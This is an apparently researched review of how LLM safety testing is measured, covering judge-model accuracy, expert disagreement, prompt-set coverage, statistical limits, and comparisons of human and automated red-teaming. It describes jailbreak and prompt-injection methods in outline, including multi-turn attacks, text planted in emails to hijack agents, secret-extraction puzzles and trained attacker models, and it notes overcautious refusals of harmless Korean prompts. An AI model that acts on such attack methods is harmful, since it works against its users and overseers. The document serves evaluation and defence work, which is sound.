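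Judge models can easily detect whether an answer gives a temperature, but have much more trouble determining whether it is right. Many of FORTRESS's questions are about whether a detail is present, so a confident answer full of errors could get a high score. The questions are also supposed to identify help beyond what is easily available elsewhere. Judging this requires knowing what the person asking could have found in a library or with a search engine, and which missing details usually stop an amateur.

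There is some evidence that judge models are weakest where specialist knowledge matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that these models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. They also graded the same answer inconsistently when the researchers translated or paraphrased it.

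Specialists can't read every answer, so a sensible selection would include a random sample, for estimating the judges' error rates, and a separate batch of the answers that look most dangerous or on which the judges disagree. For each answer, the specialist would record whether the content is correct and then how much it adds to the results of an ordinary web search on the same request. These judgments need separate columns because a correct answer may add nothing.

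### How closely judge models match people

Several studies have compared judge models' grades with people's: *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) on models that handle sound and images, *Chain of Risk* (2026) on reasoning models, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) on requests in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) on counselling conversations. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

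| Study | People | Answers | Agreement with judge | Kappa with judge | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Three annotators | 500 | 89.6% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Three annotators | 80 | 86.7% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | One annotator | 185 | – | 0.86 | – |
| *MHSafeEval* | Two domain experts | 100 | 77.9–86.8% | 0.33–0.39 | – |

Kappa is useful because raw agreement can be high by chance, and kappa corrects for this. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, two judge models agreed on 95.2% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.67. Unsafe answers were so rare that two judges who labeled answers at random, at the same rates as these models, would have agreed about 85% of the time.

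Judge models thus seem to agree with ordinary annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. Agreement is worst in the only row with domain experts, which fits the idea that experts notice things judge models miss. This is weak evidence, though, because the 100 conversations all came from categories of unsafe counselling. If the experts considered most of them harmful, there was little room for agreement beyond chance.

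### When the experts disagree

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, but experts may disagree with each other. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages. After practising together with the rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight points, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer stated the chatbot's limits.

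Their agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, was between 0.087 and 0.295 for the eight points. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention deficit disorder, where the stakes are lower. (The abstract says that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but answers that might reinforce hallucinations were marginally ahead of both.)

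More practice probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because the psychiatrists had different standards. One of them gave 92% of the answers a 2 on how well they stated the chatbot's limits. In interviews, this psychiatrist said that a good answer had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which neither of them thought was right.

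The correlations may overstate the disagreement. If most of the answers were about equally good, there were few real differences to detect, and even small disagreements would produce a low correlation. The ratings typically differed from their average by about half a point on the five-point scale. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each standard is in the profession.

More specific questions would remove some of this disagreement. Both psychiatrists could easily agree on whether an answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI. Whether it should include one is a policy question, which the tester can settle before grading and state in the report. Chemists judging whether a procedure works would probably agree more often than psychiatrists, but they could still disagree about how much the procedure helps an amateur. If they still disagree after discussion, the tester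 can calculate the ASR once from the strictest expert's grades and once from the most lenient expert's, and publish both.

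## What the number of prompts can and cannot show

Most reports give the number of prompts next to the ASR. Whether 20,000 prompts are more convincing evidence than 500 depends on their coverage and sample size. Coverage is the share of the relevant harms, attackers and ways of asking that the prompts represent. Sample size is the amount of independent evidence about whatever the prompts cover. Adding prompts can improve both, one or neither.

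In a made-up example, a program writes 100 variants of each of 200 seed prompts, which gives a software set of 20,000 prompts. Ten experts each write 50 prompts, which gives an expert set of 500. All the prompts are in English, and each is a single message.

### Gaps in coverage

A set of prompts can have gaps in its harms, attackers, languages, phrasing and number of turns. If a tester cares about 10 harms, 4 kinds of attacker, 3 languages, 5 styles of phrasing, and both single-turn and multi-turn requests, there are 1,200 combinations to consider. An automated set that includes every harm and style, but only one kind of attacker, one language and single-turn requests, covers 50 of them, or about 4%. Adding a million more variants of the same prompts would not raise that share. Listing the combinations shows which ones the set omits, though a tester doesn't need all 1,200 because some rarely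 occur in practice.

Kinds of harm are the easiest to count. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) groups 314 kinds of risk from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies into 45 broader categories. The paper also checks three earlier prompt sets against those categories. SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older sets, covered 32 (71%), HEx-PHI 23 (51%) and HarmBench 12 (26%). None of the three had prompts about automated decisions, such as whether a bank customer should get a loan.

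A set of prompts can be good even if it covers a low percentage of the listed risks. HarmBench concentrates on catastrophic risks, and a tester worried about nerve agents loses little if the set leaves out unfair market practices. AIR-BENCH covers the whole list because it was built from that list, but it covers each risk thinly. Its 5,694 prompts amount to about 18 for each of the 314 risks, and they are versions of only 1,873 base prompts, or about six per risk.

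A test set can also include a category but have very few prompts in it. The public half of FORTRESS has 65 prompts on explosives and 9 on illegal weapons. If a model handles all nine safely, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be 28%, because a model that fails 28% of the time has about a 5% chance of handling nine prompts without a failure. *ROK-FORTRESS*, the later extension, has 87 prompts on illegal weapons. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which deals with machine-learning systems in general, proposes a measure that would detect such sparse categories, because it counts a situation as a blind spot if it has fewer examples than some minimum.

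Gaps in phrasing are harder to see, because a long list of prompts looks varied until someone compares them. Golchin and Wetter compared every pair of the 520 prompts in AdvBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% were near-identical to at least one other prompt, and at 0.99, over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, with 16% at 0.85.

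The figures for the 0.95 and 0.99 similarity thresholds are more convincing than the comparison with maths problems. Two requests for a tutorial on different crimes share most of their words, so they can count as similar under a looser threshold even though a model might refuse one and answer the other. Prompts that meet the stricter thresholds are near-copies, and if a model refuses one, the other adds almost nothing to the test.

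### Moving the prompts to Korea

Translation is an easy way to add languages, and *ROK-FORTRESS* carefully tests how it affects a prompt set. Researchers at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute took 1,235 risky prompts and varied the language separately from the setting. For example, a prompt that mentions an American institution has four versions, because it can be in English or Korean and can be about either the American institution or a Korean equivalent. Prompts with no local references have only an English and a Korean version. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the prompts by hand.

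Most of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean, including most of those from Korean developers. The researchers had expected the Korean setting to get past safeguards built around Western examples, but switching the language to Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average, and moving the scenario to Korea lowered it by about 4.

Lower compliance with prompts translated into Korean doesn't show that Korean speakers get safer models. The red-teamers had refined the original prompts against American models, and a trick that depends on wording or pacing may not work after translation. To check, the researchers sent short, direct requests without the tricks. The average gap between the languages shrank to about 0.9 percentage points. Five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five open models now complied more often, by 6.0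 points.

The fall from 10 points to 0.9 is less striking because the second test measured compliance rates, which are on a different scale from the risk score. The models also complied with only 9.6% of the direct requests, which left little room for a 10-point gap. The reversal among the open models is better evidence, since low compliance can't explain why Korean became the riskier language.

Some of the improvement in Korean also came from overcaution, as refusals of the harmless prompts rose too, roughly doubling in some cases. Other studies found the opposite effect of language. Translated prompts in MultiJail, an earlier test, were more effective in languages with little training data, and CAGE, a prompt set that software adapted to Korean culture, had higher success rates than direct translations. A tester who translates an English set and gets a low ASR therefore can't tell whether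 the safeguards work in the new language or the prompts stopped working. Prompts that native speakers write and refine in that language would help distinguish these two explanations.

### One message or a conversation

The number of turns can change how models rank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, tested each of 15 commercial models with 2,006 single-turn prompts. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows seven of the models.

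| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning were nearly tied on single messages but at opposite ends of the multi-turn ranking. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results could not have known about the multi-turn difference.

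The difference between the columns can't be read as the effect of a longer conversation, because the two sets also differ in the harms they test. Profanity and hate speech had some of the highest rates in the single-turn set, while the multi-turn set had categories such as murder and extracting a model's hidden instructions. Attacks on the Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn set, but extra turns shouldn't make the same request less likely to succeed, since an attacker can always open a conversation with the message that works on its own. Measuring the effect of extra turns would require the same harms in both sets. The two Grok rows are a fairer comparison, because both configurations faced the same tests.

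Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe that models can't resist attacks without added protection. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters a finished product might have, and relied on existing labels to determine which attacks had succeeded. They acknowledge these limits and warn against reading much into the results for single categories. Most models were tested with only five multi-turn attacks per category, so the success rate in a category could only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on.

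### How many separate pieces of evidence

If a model refuses a seed prompt, it will probably refuse most rewordings of it. The 20,000 prompts in the software set are therefore worth much less than 20,000 unrelated ones. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they correct for it with the effective sample size:

effective size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

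Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each group (the variants of one seed, or the prompts by one writer), and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0, the grouping makes no difference. If r is 1, every prompt in a group has the same result, and the effective size is the number of groups.

If the correlation between variants of the same seed is 0.5 and the ASR is 5%, a variant has about a 52% chance of succeeding when another variant of that seed succeeds. The effective size of the software set is then 20,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 396.

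The expert set's effective size is also smaller than its prompt count, because each writer's habits make their prompts similar. Prompts by the same person on different subjects should have less in common than rewordings of a single request. Assuming a correlation of 0.1, the effective size is 500 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 85. The software set is still larger, but by less than five times instead of forty.

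The comparison depends on both correlations, which are assumptions. With 0.8 for the variants and 0.02 for the writers, each set would be equivalent to about 250 independent prompts. If someone recorded the seed and writer of each prompt, a tester can instead estimate the correlations from how strongly prompts in the same group succeed or fail together.

Adding variants can't raise the software set's effective size above 400 (200 ÷ 0.5). But the same number of prompts, written as 50 variants of each of 400 seeds, would give an effective size of about 784. Similarly, 50 experts writing ten prompts each would give about 263, compared with 85 for ten experts writing 50 each.

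The correction widens the margin of error considerably. With an ASR of 5%, 20,000 unrelated prompts would give a 95% margin of about 0.3 percentage points either way. The software set's margin is about 2.1 points, and the expert set's is about 4.6. In either set, a one-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

Published margins often omit this correction. Conley and Chang calculate theirs as if every multi-turn attack were independent, although there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. This gives GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate a margin of about 3.9 points. If the results within a conversation had a correlation of 0.5, which is again an assumption, the margin would be about 6.7 points.

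None of this improves coverage. An effective size of 396 provides a decent amount of evidence about single English messages like the 200 seeds, but none about Korean ones.

### When every answer is safe

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers at all. The ASR is 0%, but the true rate may be higher, and there is a simple limit on how much higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

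upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 20,000 independent prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.015%. With the effective sizes, it is about 0.76% for the software set and 3.5% for the expert set. So a developer who reports no failures in 20,000 prompts may have shown only that the model fails on fewer than one prompt in 130.

The limit is also less certain than it appears from the formula. When there are no failures, the tester can't estimate the correlation between variants from the results and has to take it from an earlier test. A cautious tester would count only the 200 seeds, which gives a limit of 1.5%.

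### Many attempts by the same person

If an attacker's attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A person who makes 100 attempts has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate per attempt is at the software set's limit of 0.76%, and a 97% chance if it is at the expert set's limit of 3.5%. The true rates may be much lower, but a perfect score on either set can't rule out these worst cases.

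The formula gives the wrong result if p is an average over prompts that differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose two models each have an ASR of 5%. On the first, every prompt has a 5% chance of working at each attempt, so after 100 attempts about 99% of the prompts have worked at least once. On the second, 5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, so after 100 attempts still only 5% have worked. A test with one attempt per prompt can't distinguish these models.

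Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how much the prompts differ. They make n attempts at each request, count the successes, and fit a curve to the chances of success across requests. The share of requests with at least one success after a larger number of attempts, N, is then about

ASR after N attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n ÷ N)^α

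The exponent α, which comes from the fitted curve, is small when many requests have almost no chance of working, and the ASR then rises slowly with more attempts. The paper states the opposite at one point. For instance, if 60% of requests have worked after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of succeeding, so its forecasts were usually too low. In one case, the actual figure was 92.6%, the simple forecast was 77.2% and the new one was 89.4%.

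In the same study, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking can depend on how many attempts the attacker is assumed to make. The two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, are small and no longer recent, and success rates may change differently with repeated attempts on better-guarded models. A judge's false alarms also accumulate over 1,000 attempts, so the "actual" rates are probably somewhat too high.

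### Why the rate isn't a probability of misuse

An ASR of 5% means that 5% of the test prompts succeeded, not that 5% of misusers would get help. The rate gives every prompt equal weight, and testers choose prompts for their difficulty or variety, or because they worked on another model. Conley and Chang describe their own figures as properties of the test, not estimates of how common misuse is.

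To estimate how often a model would give harmful answers in real use from its attack success rate (ASR) on a test, a developer would have to weight the ASR for each kind of request by how often people make that kind of request. Suppose half of a test's prompts are about scams, with an ASR of 10%, and half are about weapons, with an ASR of 2%. The overall ASR is 6%. If 99% of real risky requests are about scams and the rest are about weapons, about 9.9% of risky requests would get harmful answers. If one request in 10,000 is risky, about one in 100,000 of all requests would get a harmful answer, or about 10,000 a day for a service that handles a billion requests daily.

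All of those shares are invented. Outsiders have no good way to find the real ones, and developers know only about the misuse they detect. Even a correct figure would measure only harmful answers, and most people who receive such an answer may never act on it.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

Some of the failures that matter most may be of a kind that the test never produced. There is a surprisingly simple way to estimate how likely the next prompt is to reveal one:

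chance of a new type of failure ≈ types of failure seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they observe is to belong to an undiscovered species. If they have seen many species only once, there are probably others they haven't seen yet. *STADS* (2018) applied the idea to software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species.

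In the example, the tester picks one random variant of each of the 200 seeds. The model fails on 12 of these variants. The failures fall into six types, four of which appear only once. The estimated chance that a prompt from a new seed would reveal a new type of failure is therefore 4 ÷ 200, or about 2%.

Using all 20,000 prompts would make the estimate unreliable. A type of failure that affects one seed would probably appear in dozens of its variants, so hardly any type would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be close to zero. The tester would then conclude that nothing was left to find, even if other types remained.

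If there have been no failures, the formula gives zero, which is no help. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests counting every new kind of behaviour, harmful or not. A first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new kind is an upper limit on the chance of seeing a failure.

Small tests also leave a wide margin around the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general bound on the estimate's error, which works out at 36 percentage points for 200 tests at 95% confidence. The true figure in the example is probably close to 2%, but this bound only rules out figures above 38%.

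*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. This matters because a developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. The method works like a series of bets that the next test will reveal nothing new. The bettor loses money while new types keep appearing and wins money once they become rare. When the bettor has won enough, the developer has evidence that testing can stop.

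In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, a judge model's descriptions of the failures formed 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish even that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. Coding mistakes may be more varied than safeguard failures, so a safeguard test might need less testing than this.

More seriously, the method needs test inputs drawn from real use, or the tester must know how much more or less often each input appears in real use than in the test. The tester can then correct the count. For example, if fraud requests are twice as common in real use as in the test, each new fraud failure counts double. Red-teamers almost never know this ratio. For a hand-written set, a Good–Turing estimate of 2% applies only to the next prompt from the same writers, and a fraudster with other ideas could find failures much more often.

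### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A model can pass a test of 1,000 prompts and still fail when millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly at Anthropic, try to predict such failures before they happen. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt which draws a refusal may have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer the next time. It has three steps:

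1. Measure this chance for each prompt in a small test.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest chances and fit a line, on a suitable scale, to how the chance rises as prompts become rarer, for example from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%.
3. Extend the line to the worst prompt that one would expect among, say, 100,000.

The forecasting method was tested on requests, written in bulk by a language model, about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the true risk were 1 in 100. But without a forecast, the 900 prompts might have produced no failures and so given no warning. Over a broader range of test sizes, the forecasts for the single worst prompt were too low 34% of the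 time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because they could calculate that directly. A model can give the same help in many other words, so the chance of a useful answer may be quite different. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. In the example, the tester could forecast the results of another million prompts from the same program, but not what happens after somebody posts a new jailbreak.

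*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk from a single prompt with fewer samples than ordinary testing needs. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary attempts have a 95% chance of producing none, and a tester who saw none could conclude only that the rate is below about 0.6%. The researchers alter the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from that version and correct for how much more likely the alteration made each answer. This lets them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

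Altering the signals requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can do this but an outside tester of a commercial chatbot usually can't. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also works with internal signals. It describes its method as suited to individual rare events, and the approach of Jones and colleagues as better for anticipating when failures will appear at scale.

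### What the prompts cost

Publications rarely report what a test cost, but the available figures allow a rough comparison. Judging by Scale's wages, a FORTRESS prompt probably cost between $45 and $100 to write. At that price, the expert set would cost $22,500 to $50,000. If experts also wrote the 200 seeds, the software set would cost $9,000 to $20,000, plus a small amount for generating the variants. Dividing these totals by the effective sizes gives $265 to $590 per independent prompt for the expert set and $23 to $51 for the software set.

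Generating prompts with software can still require human work. Language models drafted the prompts for AIR-BENCH, but Zeng and colleagues report that people typically edited each one two or three times, and experts also reviewed the reworded versions.

Testing takes few model calls when each prompt needs only one answer, but adaptive attacks take many more. Attacking the 200 seeds once would take about 152,000 calls with the TAP loop and 2,800 with AutoRedTeamer. Repeated attempts also increase the total, but forecasting can reduce how many are needed. Feng and colleagues needed 159,000 attempts to measure success after 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, but only 15,900 to forecast it.

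Grading by hand can cancel the whole advantage of the software set. If a person needs five minutes per answer, grading takes about 42 hours for the expert set and about 1,667 for the software set. At $30 an hour, that costs $1,250 and $50,000 respectively. High throughput therefore depends on judge models, with people checking a sample.

Li and colleagues found that combining a cheap automatic judge with human checks on some of the sessions reduced the number of human labels needed for the same assurance from 3,045 to 896. The judge's mistakes added uncertainty, so they had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The combination saves money if a human label costs more than about three times as much as running a session and grading it automatically.

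The software set could also be much smaller. With ten variants per seed instead of 100, it would have 2,000 prompts and an effective size of about 364, compared with 396 for the full 20,000. The tester could use the resources saved to add another 200 seeds, possibly in Korean, with ten variants each. This would give 4,000 prompts with an effective size of about 727.

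## What happened when people and software tested the same models

In 2024, human red-teamers easily beat the automated attacks of the time on a shared list of harmful requests. By mid-2026, OpenAI had trained an attacker model that did far better than people at a different task, hijacking AI agents. The studies in between disagree about whether people or software do better. Software improved over those two years, but the studies also counted success differently and gave people and software different budgets.

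### People against six automated methods

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defences built on the same small model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. People and software both tried to get harmful answers to 240 HarmBench requests. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request in a chat window. If the attempt only partly worked, or a reviewer rejected it, another red-teamer started from scratch, up to a limit of three people per request. The software attacks used six published methods with their default settings.

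| Defence | People | Best single automated method | Any of the automated methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The software figures for CYGNET come from an earlier paper whose set-up may have differed, so only the first three rows are a proper comparison. In those rows, people beat all six methods combined by 20 to 65 percentage points, which is far too much to be chance with 240 requests.

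The grading didn't favour the people either. A human success had to pass checks by the red-teamer, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o, which rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved. Only GPT-4o and one person checked each automated success.

But only the people could hold a conversation. About 92% of their successes took more than one message, so they succeeded with a single message on only about 6% of the requests, close to what the best automated method achieved against RR and LAT. The 6% figure understates how well people can do with one message, because they had no reason to stop at one. Still, the experiment can't separate human skill from the advantage of a conversation. Limiting some of the people to one message would have helped, as Li and colleagues suggest for future work. They also warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that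 people are better.

In another test, the red-teamers tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model trained to forget it. The 30-minute limit per question was too short for people without technical biosecurity experience, so Li and colleagues removed it. The red-teamers spent 240 hours on 43 questions, about five and a half hours each. Their success rate was 25.6 points higher than that of the six automated methods combined, but lower than their rate against any of the four defences in the table. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need subject knowledge to get highly technical answers.

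The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence would better resist human attacks. CYGNET appeared safer than RR in the automated tests, but the red-teamers got past CYGNET more often.

### Better software since 2024

RR is the published version of a defence called circuit breakers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked circuit breakers with newer software and reported a 100% success rate on HarmBench. The six older methods had a combined success rate of 8.3%. The two tests may have used different models and requests, but such differences probably don't explain a gap this large.

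Some of the improvement came from people. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large computing budget and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. Li and colleagues ran every method at its default settings. An automated attack that experts have adapted to a particular defence can be much stronger than the same kind of attack without those changes, but results tables list both as "automated".

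Software can now carry out attacks over several turns too, as it did in Conley and Chang's tests for Cisco. If the 2024 experiment were repeated with several turns for both people and software, the gap between their results would probably be much smaller.

### Thirty puzzles

In the largest comparison, software seems to have done better than people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles on Crucible, a website run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. In a typical puzzle, the user tries to make a language model reveal a secret string of characters. Users could type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them.

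The headline figures are based on user-puzzle pairs, each covering everything one person tried on one puzzle. Of the 347 pairs that involved any automation, 69.5% ended in success, compared with 47.6% of the roughly 6,300 others. (The abstract gives 5.2% as the share of users who used automation, but based on the paper's other numbers, this appears to be the share of pairs.) The success rate per message was only 1.97%.

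The main problem with the comparison is that users chose their own method. Someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot probably has more skill, time and interest than someone who types a few messages and leaves. The median user sent 18 messages in total, and 41% of users never solved a puzzle. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8.0. Much of the gap between 69.5% and 47.6% could therefore come from differences between committed and casual users.

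The mix of puzzles explains little of the gap, though the mix of people could still explain a lot. Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate hard puzzles, which could distort the comparison. But weighting the manual success rate on each puzzle by how often people automated that puzzle gives about 48%, almost the same as before. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although for some of them this rests on only one or two automated successes.

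The researchers also had to identify which sessions were automated. They first sorted sessions by length, treating those with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as usually manual. This makes persistence part of the definition of automation. Judge models then classified the less obvious sessions, but their results differed. Claude 3.7 marked 580 sessions as automated, while GPT-4o marked 881.

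More than half of the pairs counted as automated (187 of 347) mixed automated and manual sessions. These succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated pairs, so including them lowered the overall success rate for automation. It is unclear which sessions in the mixed pairs found the secret. On the extreme assumption that people found it by hand in all 118 successful mixed pairs, software solved only 123 of the 347, or 35%. The lower rate for mixed pairs doesn't show that mixing is a bad idea, because many of these users may have written a program only after failing by hand.

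Successful manual attempts were often faster than successful automated ones, with median times of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes. (The abstract puts the difference at 5.2 times, but these medians give 7.7.) This is weak evidence that people are quicker. Few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes, so the manual successes include most of the easy puzzles. The times for single puzzles also look unreliable. The paper gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes for a puzzle that its table lists as unsolved by hand.

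Software is also better suited to puzzles than to harmful requests. The website can instantly check whether a secret string is right, so a program can send thousands of messages and detect when one has worked. Answers to harmful requests must be scored by a judge that makes mistakes, and an answer that looks harmful may be useless. Mulla and colleagues' results are decent evidence that persistence helps, but they provide little evidence about whether people or programs would find more harmful answers.

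### One person or several hundred

People's success rate depends heavily on who takes part. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 11 similar puzzles. Of the 217 active players, 98% solved the easiest puzzle and 34% solved the last. Players counted as active only if they had solved at least one puzzle, so the 98% was almost inevitable. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the easiest puzzle and 15% solved the last.

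Of the 124 players who solved at least ten puzzles, 73 (59%) solved the last one, compared with one of the other 93. Because the last puzzle counted toward the ten, these figures slightly exaggerate the contrast. A program that solved the last puzzle half the time would do much better on it than the average active player, but worse than the players who solved at least ten.

Nasr and colleagues compared people and software on the same 29 scenarios. In each, the attacker plants text that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

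Nasr and colleagues give several reasons to be careful with these figures. Open contests attract both experts and beginners, so average results can understate what a skilled attacker could do. Software makes far more attempts than people do in the same time, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the resources used. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the automated search treated all scenarios alike.

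The comparison with the whole group put the software at a particular disadvantage, because many people tried each scenario independently, while the software had only one run and its results varied a lot between runs. If its failures were due only to chance, a second run would have raised its success rate to about 90%. The real improvement would probably have been smaller, because some scenarios may have been too hard for the software regardless of the number of runs.

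### More capable attacker models

Attacker models have become more capable along with all other models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They removed the safety training from 22 openly available models so that none would refuse to attack. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts at each request.

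The attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science. More capable targets were harder to attack, and success fell quickly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

Panfilov and colleagues describe this with the gap between the two scores. They first convert each score p to its logit, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

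logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The typical relationship across their targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target have the same score, the predicted ASR is about 31%. To forecast how human red-teamers would do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula predicts an ASR of about 64% against a model that scores 80%, and about 11% against one that scores 95%. On this forecast, people will become much less effective as models improve.

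I would put little weight on the forecast for people, because no people took part in the experiment. An exam score may be a reasonable way to compare two models' skill, but a person who is bad at exams can be very good at deception. People also learn from each success and share what works, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may also protect their more capable models better, so the targets' exam scores may partly reflect the effort put into safeguards. Four early Llama models fit this explanation, since they were much harder to attack than expected from their scores, probably because of unusually strict safety training.

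A model's general ability doesn't always determine how well it attacks other models. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested faithfulness (roughly, whether a model sticks to the material it was given) and found that the small Phi-3.5-mini was the best attacker. It succeeded 10.3% of the time against one target and 13.0% against another, compared with 6.7% and 7.3% for the much larger Qwen2-72B. Making a model misreport a text is quite different from getting weapons advice out of it, but the result is a reason not to assume that the largest model is the best attacker.

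Training can also make an attacker better than its general ability would suggest. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 against a range of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also trained the targets at the same time, so the attacker had to keep finding new weaknesses. On ten internal tests of stealing data from an AI agent, GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

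OpenAI also compared its attacker models with people, using scenarios from a 2025 contest in which human red-teamers had tried to hijack AI agents. It replaced the text a person had planted in each scenario with text written by a model, and tested the new attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had a single attack and could not test it first. It did better when it could try drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the people.

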